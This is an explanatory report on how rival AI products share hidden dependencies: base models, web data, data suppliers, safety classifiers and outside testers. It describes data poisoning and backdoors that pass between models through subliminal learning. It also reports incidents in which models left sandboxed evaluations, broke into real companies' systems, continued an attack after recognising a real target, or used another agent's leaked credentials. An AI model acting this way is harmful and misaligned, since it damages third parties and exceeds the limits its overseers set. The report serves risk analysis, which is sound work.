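Two vendors that each train a model and run it on their own machines may still have started from the same open model. Alibaba, Meta, DeepSeek and others publish the weights of some of their models (the billions of numbers that training produces), so anyone can download these models and fine-tune them. Suppose the insurer's two vendors both started from Alibaba's Qwen. An outage at one would leave the other working, but both assistants may have kept some of Qwen's mistakes.

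### How much of the base model changes

To fine-tune a model, a developer collects examples of the task, such as old claims with good summaries. A training program then adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the model's answers closer to the examples. In full fine-tuning, the program can change every weight. This takes a lot of memory, so many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the base model's weights and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter.

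Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the arithmetic. A model keeps most of its weights in large tables. For a table W₀, LoRA trains two thin tables, B and A, and the fine-tuned model uses

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

The rank, r, is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α sets the size of the change. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Multiplying B by A gives a full-sized table, so the adapter can shift every weight, but only in simple patterns. Removing the adapter restores the base model exactly.

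In both methods, the weights change only in response to the developer's examples. If the insurer's vendor trains on many claims with exclusion clauses, the training will probably correct some of Qwen's mistakes about such claims. A fault that none of the examples touch is more likely to remain, because the training includes nothing that would correct it.

### The families on Hugging Face

Most developers of open models publish them on the hub, a website run by Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models there and traced which came from which. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 18 direct descendants, five of them fine-tunes and the rest compressed copies. Only two of the 18 had descendants of their own, but the whole family grew to 147 models over five generations. Some lines of descent on the hub are nearly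 40 generations long.

A derived model's description is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models have descriptions that mention automatic generation. A warning about a fault in the base model could easily be left out. Laufer and colleagues could count only the links that developers had recorded, so some models that look unrelated may share an ancestor.

Qwen has the largest family of derived models. Hugging Face counted 151,448 of them on its hub in an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research. That is 4.7 times as many as Meta's Llama has, which implies about 32,000 for Llama. Google's models have 82,506 derivatives. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* gives about 6,000 for DeepSeek in mid-2025.

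These totals depend heavily on what counts as a descendant. The same Hugging Face article reports that in mid-2025, 113,000 models used Qwen as a base, but more than 200,000 carried a Qwen label. Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba claims over 300,000 derivatives, perhaps because the company includes models published elsewhere. Many entries are also compressed copies or experiments that nobody uses. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* excludes models with five or fewer downloads and still finds that in 2025 fine-tunes became more concentrated on five families: Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Google's models and DeepSeek.

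These figures don't measure commercial use, but they suggest that two vendors who each say they have their own model could well have fine-tuned the same base model.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that the model started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. It confirmed the link only after users noticed references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 also started from Kimi K2.5's weights. A developer who used Kimi to check Composer's code would have been checking it with the model Composer was built from.

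Cursor changed Kimi far more than a small adapter would. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company first trained Kimi further on a large set of mostly computer code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted programming tasks and all of its weights were adjusted to favour good solutions. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing work behind the finished model had gone into the base. But that figure measures only the amount of work, and extensive training on code may have little effect on a fault unrelated to code.

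An experiment in the same report suggests that a model's starting point still affects it after later training. Cursor gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of extra training on code, then trained them all with the same reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better beforehand also earned higher rewards afterwards. This is evidence that skill carries over, and some faults probably do too.

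### Shared data, shared models and shared failures

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, ran an early test of whether systems with a common component fail the same people. They divided the share of people whom every system failed by the share expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if two systems each fail 10% of people, 1% of people would be failed by both by chance. If the observed share is 3%, the measure is 3.

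The first experiments tested the effect of sharing training data. The researchers used German loan records and US census records to train separate models to predict different things about the same person, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. In one version, all the models learned from the same people's records, and in the other, each model learned from different people in the same dataset. Models trained on the same records were usually wrong about more of the same people. Each model's error rate was almost identical in the two versions, so a buyer who tested each model's accuracy separately would have missed the difference.

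Sharing a foundation model had less consistent effects. In one test, models had to detect earrings or necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some were built on CLIP, a model trained on a broad collection of images and text, while others learned from the celebrity photographs alone. Bommasani and colleagues expected the CLIP-based models to fail in more similar ways, but the models trained from scratch were the more alike in their failures. They suspect that the models trained from scratch had all picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's broader training made the models built on it less prone to this.

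In tests with both images and text, freezing the shared base model and training only a final layer gave more uniform outcomes than fine-tuning all the weights. For text, the researchers also tried a method that left 99.92% of the base model's weights unchanged. Its outcomes were about as varied as those of full fine-tuning, so the share of weights a vendor changes is a poor guide to how many faults remain.

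These were small models that sorted pictures and text into categories, and each model in a group had a different task. The text experiments compared failure rates for men and women, rather than for individuals, because the datasets had no individuals in common. The insurer's two assistants, by contrast, would read the same claim for the same purpose, so a shared fault would have more chances to appear in both.

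In a later experiment, Hopkins and colleagues found that when a base model met certain fairness standards, models fine-tuned from it faced a different trade-off between fairness and accuracy, even if the later developer defined fairness differently. The base model's developer had therefore partly determined how much accuracy the later developer would have to give up to make its model fair.

### Traits passed on through lists of numbers

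In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from a related model through data that never refers to the trait. They called this subliminal learning. In one example, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a student model on the lists. When the teacher and student had the same base model, the student could develop the teacher's preference for owls.

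van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with Qwen, Google's Gemma and Ministral, a model from Mistral. Each teacher wrote 30,000 answers, from which they kept 10,000 for training. They compared each student with a control that had learned from the numbers of a teacher without any special preference. When they asked Qwen students for a favourite politician, the control named Trump in about 0.06% of answers. The student of a teacher with a preference for Trump named him in about 78%.

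The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. It was also weaker when teacher models wrote chess moves instead of numbers. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal.

Checking the training data would probably not have revealed the teachers' preferences. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell lists by teachers with a preference apart from the others, and it did barely better than guessing. Qwen normally refused to name a favourite politician 20–25% of the time, but training on these lists also made it refuse less often.

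*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) explains part of the mechanism. Most of the effect comes from a few places in the lists where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. As the student learns to reproduce those numbers, its internal calculations shift in nearly the same direction as the teacher's. A model with a different base arranges its calculations differently, so the same numbers won't necessarily push it towards owls.

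*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also cites work in which backdoors passed between models in this way. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input triggers it. If the insurer's second vendor trained its Qwen model on summaries written by the first vendor's Qwen model, the second model could pick up a backdoor from the first, even if the vendor had checked that every summary was harmless.

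These experiments show that models can pick up traits during fine-tuning, but they do not measure how often a backdoor already in Qwen would survive a vendor's training on insurance claims. The reasoning about untouched faults suggests it often would, because ordinary claims are unlikely to contain the trigger.

### How much depends on the shared base

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether subliminal learning requires a common base in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used the small research models Pythia and OLMo and varied what teacher and student had in common. They counted a student as a clear case if it favoured the teacher's preferred animal more than every control student did.

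| Teacher and student | Students that were clear cases | Median increase among clear cases |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
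| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can transfer between models without a common base, but a common base makes transfer much more frequent and usually much larger. Transfer between model families may disappear in bigger models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen on numbers from an OLMo teacher that liked cats, and Qwen then named cats in 1.2% of answers, down from 2.0% before. Tests in the other direction also found no real transfer.

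Researchers disagree about whether full fine-tuning prevents the effect. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest with adapters of intermediate rank and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues observed it under full fine-tuning, but in a model with only 160 million weights, while Composer 2's base has about a trillion. Full fine-tuning may well reduce the risk, but a vendor should not count on it to eliminate it.

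The effect can also depend on the instructions that come before a question. Nief and colleagues used Qwen's standard opening instructions when they trained a student from a teacher that liked wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with those instructions, but in only 12.9% without them. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. They take this as a sign that subliminal learning is fragile, and that fragility probably makes accidental transfer less common. But a buyer who tests a model with different instructions from those in the product could miss the trait.

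### One hub for most open models

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) called Hugging Face a potential "chokepoint" when the platform held about 300,000 models. By the end of 2025, it had more than two million public models and 13 million users, according to Hugging Face (2026).

An outage at the hub could delay new installations, but it would not stop a product whose vendor had already downloaded the weights. Tampering is more dangerous, because an intruder who altered a popular base model could reach everyone who downloaded it afterwards. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's AI agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. A vendor can protect itself by keeping a copy of the weights and a digital fingerprint of the file, which would reveal any later change.

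Some downloads also pass through an intermediary. The August 2026 report ranks Unsloth, which republishes other developers' models in forms that are easier to fine-tune, as the third-largest source of derived models. Van der Weijden and colleagues downloaded both Qwen and Gemma from Unsloth's pages, so their comparison of two rival families relied on the same intermediary.

Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (2026). Nvidia designs many of the chips that run open models, and the purchase would also give it ownership of the main place to get those models. The Next Web reports that Nvidia promised to keep Hugging Face open.

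### Can vendors make an open base their own?

Vendors who use open models can argue that sharing a base is much safer than sharing a provider, and for loss of service this is largely true. When Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model disappeared from every host. Moonshot cannot switch off Composer 2 in the same way, because Cursor has its own copy of the weights. An outage at Alibaba would not stop either of the insurer's vendors, although a government ban on Chinese models could stop both.

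The argument also partly applies to hidden traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* examined a student model's adapter alongside the base model and identified what the student had picked up, without seeing the training data. Only the provider could do this with a closed model. But a vendor has to look for the problem, and its customers can inspect the finished model only if the vendor also gives them that model's weights.

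Repair is harder because each vendor has to fix its own copy, as with copied inference code. If Alibaba corrects a fault in a new version of Qwen, each vendor has to fine-tune that version and test its product again, because an adapter trained for the old weights may not work properly with the new ones. Some vendors may not know which base their model came from.

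## What training data and data suppliers do rival models share?

Suppose the insurer replaces its two Qwen-based assistants with one that runs on GPT and one that runs on Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic built these models separately, but may have trained them on many of the same web pages and paid the same outside experts to improve them.

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, it learns to answer questions and follow instructions using examples and ratings from people or other models. A finished model no longer needs its training data, so rival models will keep working if a shared data supplier closes down. But shared data can lead them to make the same mistakes, and an attacker who tampers with it could affect them all.

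### One archive of the web

Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007, copies billions of web pages and gives the archive away. Mozilla's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* calls it one of the most important sources of training data for generative AI since OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020. An investigation by The Atlantic, as summarised by PPC Land, names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among the companies that have trained models on the archive.

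Many developers use a filtered version of the Common Crawl archive. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that two public datasets, FineWeb and DCLM, come entirely from Common Crawl, as do 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset behind the Olmo 3 models. A developer who combined all three for variety would still rely almost entirely on one archive.

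Filtering can also leave the same gaps in several models. Dolma 3 and DCLM use the same program to extract text from web pages, so anything it drops is missing from both. When Graf and colleagues placed test comments in copies of real pages, the program dropped 28% of the comments. Dolma 3's filters then discard pages that do not appear to be in English. If the rules on flood insurance in one Brazilian state appear online only in Portuguese, models trained only on text filtered this way would probably get them wrong.

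False information spreads in a similar way. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the text on a page, whether or not that text is true. If most pages about a claims deadline contain the same wrong date, GPT and Claude could both learn it, and the clerk would get the same wrong answer from both assistants. Good retrieval software could prevent this mistake by giving both models the actual policy.

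OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish full lists of the data used to train their current models. They also run their own crawlers, which may collect different pages from Common Crawl's and filter them differently. This makes them less dependent on Common Crawl, but every crawler will probably still collect a false claim that is repeated on thousands of websites.

### Code and reference works

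OpenAI listed Wikipedia as part of the training data for GPT-3, and Meta listed Wikipedia and public code from GitHub for its first Llama model. Both companies have said much less about the data behind later models.

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. It may have more influence than this suggests, because other websites copy it and developers sometimes train a model on it several times.

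In code, the most likely shared fault is a bad practice, such as copying unsafe examples, which Oligo Security warned about. If two models learned from the same public code, one might write an unsafe function and the other might approve it because both were trained on many examples like it.

### How many poisoned documents are enough?

Someone can also deliberately put bad data on the web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much bad data an attacker would need (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor that made a model write gibberish whenever its prompt contained a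 certain phrase.

A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

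The experiment did not test whether one set of documents could reach several developers. Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, so they did not have to get through a crawler or a filter. The researchers also did not assess whether the backdoor would survive post-training. Anthropic adds that it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for behaviour more harmful than producing gibberish.

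Graf and colleagues examined how much planted text would get through Dolma 3's filters. They simulated this without posting anything on real websites, and estimated that outsiders could get text into the final dataset through about 0.13% of crawled pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents. Another developer's filters might let through more or less. But different filters would not necessarily protect the insurer, because different copies of the same text could reach each developer.

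Evidence is mixed on whether ordinary post-training removes behaviour planted through training data. Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The heaviest dose made the largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, prefer the favoured company 19 percentage points more often, but the difference fell to 2.6 points after ordinary post-training. However, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a backdoor could survive ordinary post-training in models with up to 4 billion weights. The two studies planted different behaviours, so their results do not contradict each other.

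If one poisoned source entered the training data of both GPT and Claude, the same phrase in a claim file could trigger a backdoor in both assistants. The clerk would notice gibberish at once, but might miss a subtler backdoor that made both summaries recommend payment. Nobody has publicly shown such a backdoor in two companies' commercial models.

### Mercor and the experts behind several models

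For post-training, developers pay people to write good answers and to rate the model's answers. Mercor, a start-up founded in 2023, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists for this work. Nolan (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as customers in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) adds Google.

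About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that develop foundation models. The figure comes from a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) summarises in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. According to the same article, Scale AI, a larger competitor, has long served OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

Two laboratories that share a supplier do not necessarily share data. Mercor, for example, makes custom datasets for its customers. But the same people, or people with the same training, may work for both laboratories. If the lawyers who rate summaries for each laboratory prefer short ones, both models could learn to leave out exceptions. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens, because laboratories keep their rating instructions secret. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports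 that Mercor did not tell workers whose model they were training, so the workers may not know either.

The best-documented breach at a shared data supplier is Mercor's, which followed the LiteLLM compromise of March 2026. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, said it had contained the incident, and hired outside investigators. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have Mercor's data and published samples.

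| Question | What the companies confirmed | What others claimed |
|---|---|---|
| How did the attackers get in? | Through LiteLLM, according to Mercor | Lapsus$ claimed the theft but did not make clear how it got the data |
| What did they take? | Mercor had not given the full extent by early April | About 4 terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents |
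| Did they get AI developers' training data? | OpenAI said it was checking its own datasets | Unconfirmed reports said that datasets and details of secret projects might have leaked |

TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reports that the 4-terabyte figure came from Lapsus$ and that Mercor had not validated it, although The Next Web presents it as Mercor's own finding. TechCrunch examined a sample that included material referring to Slack messages, as well as videos that appeared to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Futurism concludes that customers' sensitive information very likely leaked. That suspicion is reasonable, but the sample as described does not establish that the stolen files contained any laboratory's training data.

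Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. Wired first reported the pause, and a Meta spokesperson later confirmed it to the Wall Street Journal, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Meta had not resumed work by late July, 茄子 reports. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated the breach, which it said did not affect its users' data, according to Benzinga. Anthropic had not commented publicly by 4 April. Mercor also faced at least seven class-action lawsuits, mostly over contractors' personal data, and strongly disputed their claims.

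Most of Mercor's large customers seem to have stayed. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them in July.

Nothing public suggests that the attackers changed any training data or that the breach affected any model's answers. An intruder who could edit a supplier's files might do more lasting damage than one who only copied them. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the examples used to fine-tune Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. They note that an attacker might infiltrate the contractors who supply such examples, and that researchers have studied this risk less than poisoning through the web.

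### Training on a rival's answers

A developer can also get training examples from another model, which is much cheaper than paying lawyers and doctors. This is called distillation. It is a standard technique, and large laboratories use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Most of the controversy is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with it. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

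Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It did not publish the underlying records, and its announcement includes no reply from the accused companies. Fortune (2026) and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) both attribute the figures to Anthropic. Outside confirmation would be valuable because Anthropic competes with all three developers and used the announcement to argue for controls on chip exports to China. Anthropic also could not directly see how the developers used the answers.

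If the allegations are true, several rival models may have picked up Claude's mistakes. A model trained on another model's answers learns to reproduce them, including the wrong ones, unless the developer filters those out. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria to guide its own model's training. A model trained this way could learn to produce the kind of answer Claude grades highly, even on questions Claude never answered.

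A model trained on another model's outputs may not pick up all of its behaviors. Anthropic argues that models made through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, so they might share its factual mistakes but not its refusals. Hidden traits like those in the number-list experiments also pass much less readily between models built on different base models.

Distillation could connect products that seem unrelated. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on Claude's answers, a developer who used Claude to check code from Cursor's Composer 2 would be using a model that had indirectly helped train Composer. Anthropic does not say which versions of Kimi its allegation covers, so this link is only a possibility.

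A developer may also train on a rival model's answers by accident, because people post them on web pages that crawlers later collect. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore each be unintentionally learning from the other's models.

### Does shared data explain shared mistakes?

In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from six families and found that some failed on the same questions more often than the questions' difficulty would explain. They compared only the models' answers, so they could not determine why two models made the same mistake. The cause could be training on the same web pages, distillation or similar post-training methods.

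To separate these causes, researchers would have to train models that differed only in whether they shared a particular source. Bommasani and colleagues did this with small models, and the models trained on the same people's records usually failed more of the same people. Repeating the test with models the size of GPT or Claude would mean training several of them just for the comparison, at enormous cost. Rival developers' use of overlapping data is well established, but it is not known how many of their models' shared mistakes come from it.

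## Do rival products rely on the same safety classifiers and testers?

Two models from different companies, trained on different data, can still rely on the same safety classifier, because a vendor can download one or call another company's over the internet instead of building its own. Developers also have outside firms test their models before release, and four of the largest have used the same firm. A flaw in a shared classifier or test can affect products whose models have little else in common.

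### Before the model, after it or both

A vendor can run a safety classifier on the user's request, the model's answer, or both. A check on the request can block it before the model does any work. Checking the answer can catch harmful text that came from an innocent-looking request, but the user has to wait for the check.

Where a safety classifier is placed affects how much two products share. If both products screen requests with the same classifier, the same request gets the same verdict in each. If the classifier screens answers instead, it may block one product's answer and pass the other's, because the two models write different text.

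Classifiers usually give each text a score, often between 0 and 1, and the vendor chooses the threshold above which the product blocks the text. Suppose a product receives 1,000 harmful requests and 100,000 legitimate ones. With the threshold at 0.9, the classifier might miss 120 harmful requests and wrongly block 300 legitimate ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 might reduce the missed requests to 50 but increase the wrongly blocked ones to 2,000. About two-thirds of the blocked requests would then be harmless, because legitimate requests are so much more common.

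Two products that use the same classifier are not independent, even if their vendors set different thresholds. The stricter product blocks everything the more lenient one blocks, so any harmful request the stricter one misses gets past both.

### Three models behind one classifier

Suppose three products run on three different models, and all three use this classifier at the lower threshold, where it misses 5% of harmful requests. If someone sends each product the same 1,000 requests for help with forging medical reports, the classifier blocks 950 and passes the same 50 to all three models. If the models answer whatever reaches them, all three products help with the same 50 forgeries. Using different models adds protection only if the models themselves refuse some requests. If each model refuses 80% of those 50, each product answers ten.

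Separate classifiers would not always be safer. If three products each had their own, with the same 5% miss rate but unrelated mistakes, about one harmful request in 8,000 would get past all three. But about 143 in 1,000 would get past at least one, and a forger who can try every product needs only one. Separate classifiers let fewer harmful requests through when every request has to pass all of them before any model answers.

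Separate classifiers are clearly better for limiting the effect of wrong refusals. A life insurance claim may describe a suicide in detail, and a classifier may mistake it for a request about self-harm. If an insurer uses two assistants with the same classifier, and it wrongly blocks 2% of 100,000 claims, both assistants refuse the same 2,000. If each had its own classifier with the same error rate and their mistakes were unrelated, only about 40 claims would be refused by both. When just one assistant refused a claim, the clerk could use the other.

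### Who relies on which classifier

Meta publishes the weights of its classifier, Llama Guard, so vendors can run their own copies. OpenAI runs a moderation service, and Microsoft offers Azure AI Content Safety through its cloud. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run Perspective API since 2017. The API scores how "toxic" a comment is, which roughly means rude enough to make people leave a discussion.

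A buyer usually cannot see which safety classifiers a product uses. Public records of use are most complete for Perspective. Jigsaw (2021) reported that it handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) lists the New York Times, Vox Media and OpenWeb among the companies that built it into their comment systems.

AI developers used Perspective too, although Jigsaw had designed it for readers' comments. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Google and DeepMind reported that they removed flagged text before training, and Cohere described a related method. Perspective flags African-American English and posts by gay and transgender people too often, so this filtering can leave the same gaps in several developers' models. If researchers then use Perspective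 to grade those models, they will not be able to tell from the grades what the filter removed.

Every customer also shared Perspective's flaws. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its published documentation did not mention. In one test, it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Jigsaw itself reported that in its early tests, Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues caution that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented, so the amount of criticism does not show that it is worse than closed competitors.

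Even two versions of one classifier can disagree widely. Jigsaw retrained Perspective, its toxicity classifier, without giving users a fixed version to return to. In 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of test prompts. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number counted as toxic fell by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used benchmark, although the models had not changed.

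OpenAI's moderation service carries a similar risk. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it has thirteen fixed categories, and OpenAI can replace the underlying model without changing its name. A change could therefore reach many products at once. With Llama Guard, each vendor decides when to install a new version and writes its own policy on what to block. Two vendors using the same version of Llama Guard could still refuse different requests, but they would probably share mistakes caused by its training, such as misreading a dialect.

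### The closure of Perspective

Perspective is due to close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. Jigsaw accepted requests from new users until February 2026, so existing users had at least ten months' notice, but it offers them no direct help moving to another tool.

The closure's effect on a product depends on how its developers handled missing scores. A product that won't publish or answer anything without a score stops working, while one that lets everything through keeps running without screening, and its operator may not notice. A newspaper could have staff read comments instead, but staff could not keep up with an AI product that answers thousands of requests a minute.

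In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread on the official support forum for Discourse forum software, one small operator wrote that Perspective was the only toxicity tool they had. Others proposed switching to general-purpose language models, and one recommended a current version of Gemini. Gemini would replace the lost service, but Google makes both products, so the forum would still depend on the same company.

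Hartmann and colleagues describe Detoxify, another replacement for Perspective, as the most used open alternative. Its developers trained it on data from three competitions run by Jigsaw, Perspective's developer. A vendor that downloads Detoxify no longer has to worry about Jigsaw closing a service, but may still end up with some of Perspective's mistakes.

Researchers lose the ability to recheck old results. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, but this record cannot be used to score new text.

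### Irregular's tests

Irregular, an Israeli security company, tests how well unreleased models can hack. In its capture-the-flag tests, a model must break into a simulated computer system and find hidden information. Developers often switch off the model's usual safeguards for such tests to measure what it can do. In 2026 four developers disclosed that their models had reached the internet during tests with Irregular and broken into real systems.

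| Developer | Disclosed | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Broke into the systems of three organisations; in one case, reached a database with several hundred rows of real data |
| OpenAI | 4 August | Exploited a flaw in a real website and used credentials found during the attack |
| Meta | 6 August | Exploited a flaw in another company's service |
| Google | 18 September | Guessed passwords at one company and used publicly posted credentials at two others |

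The July attack on Hugging Face was a separate incident, in which OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a closed environment. Irregular had left its environment connected to the internet by mistake.

Anthropic's incidents did involve Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) names the firm and blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access. It later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that it says its first search missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four occurred in tests built by the same partner.

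Irregular says all the disclosures concern one problem. When Meta confirmed its incident, a spokesperson called it the "exact same evaluation," according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that engineers had invented a company name for a simulated target without realising it matched a real web address. Models from several developers mistook the real site for the target and attacked it. After Google's disclosure, Irregular told Sabin that the same security issues had caused that incident (*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026).

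Anthropic's three July disclosures involved three different scenarios, so "one evaluation" is too narrow a description. Only one scenario involved the matching name. In another, Claude published a malicious Python package on PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third, it scanned about 9,000 targets online and broke into a company's application. All three scenarios had internet access that should have been closed. The incidents also happened in different months. Constantin (2026) dates them to May in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, but Anthropic dates its own earliest ones to January and April.

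Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, has blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Lahav has given few technical details, so it is unclear whether one wrong setting affected every test or engineers made the same mistake repeatedly.

### How one tester's mistake reaches several developers

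A tester builds a scenario once and runs it on many customers' models, so a mistake in the scenario affects all of them. The developers' own checks should have added protection, but none of the four developers reported a breach until Anthropic, prompted by the Hugging Face attack, began searching its records on 23 July. OpenAI and Meta learned of their incidents from Irregular.

The models did not all behave the same way once they were online. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and continued the attack, while a newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Sabin reports that Google's model also stopped. The outcome depended on the model once the shared barrier had failed, as it would after the failure of a shared classifier. Anthropic warns against reading much into the differences, because the models faced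 different situations.

The victims were outside organisations. Irregular says it has no evidence that anyone breached its customers' systems or leaked their data. But a tester with access to several developers' unreleased models would be an attractive target for an intruder.

A less obvious fault in a shared test could do more harm to buyers. If the test doesn't check for a weakness, several rival models may go on sale with that weakness. Two vendors might then show an insurer good results from the same tester, and the insurer might count these as two independent assurances even though both rely on the same method.

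A problem at a shared tester can also delay several developers at once. OpenAI said in August that Irregular had paused the affected tests. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular then cut off internet access for every model it tested. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident in the same weeks, after it deliberately gave models internet access without clearly telling them how they could use it. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in that test, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another developer's model. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that the other developer's agent had left publicly visible. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).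 A developer that used both testers would have had tests on hold at each in early August.

### Why developers still share testers

If every developer used a different tester, it would be hard to tell whether one model had scored higher because it was more dangerous or because its test was easier. A shared tester can give two models the same task, tools and time limit, but it still has to run the test the same way for each developer. If only one model had internet access, for example, their scores would not be comparable. A source told Sabin that Irregular and its customers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

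A shared tester can also spread warnings quickly. Anthropic told Irregular about its three incidents on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. With four separate testers, OpenAI might have had to wait for Anthropic's public announcement.

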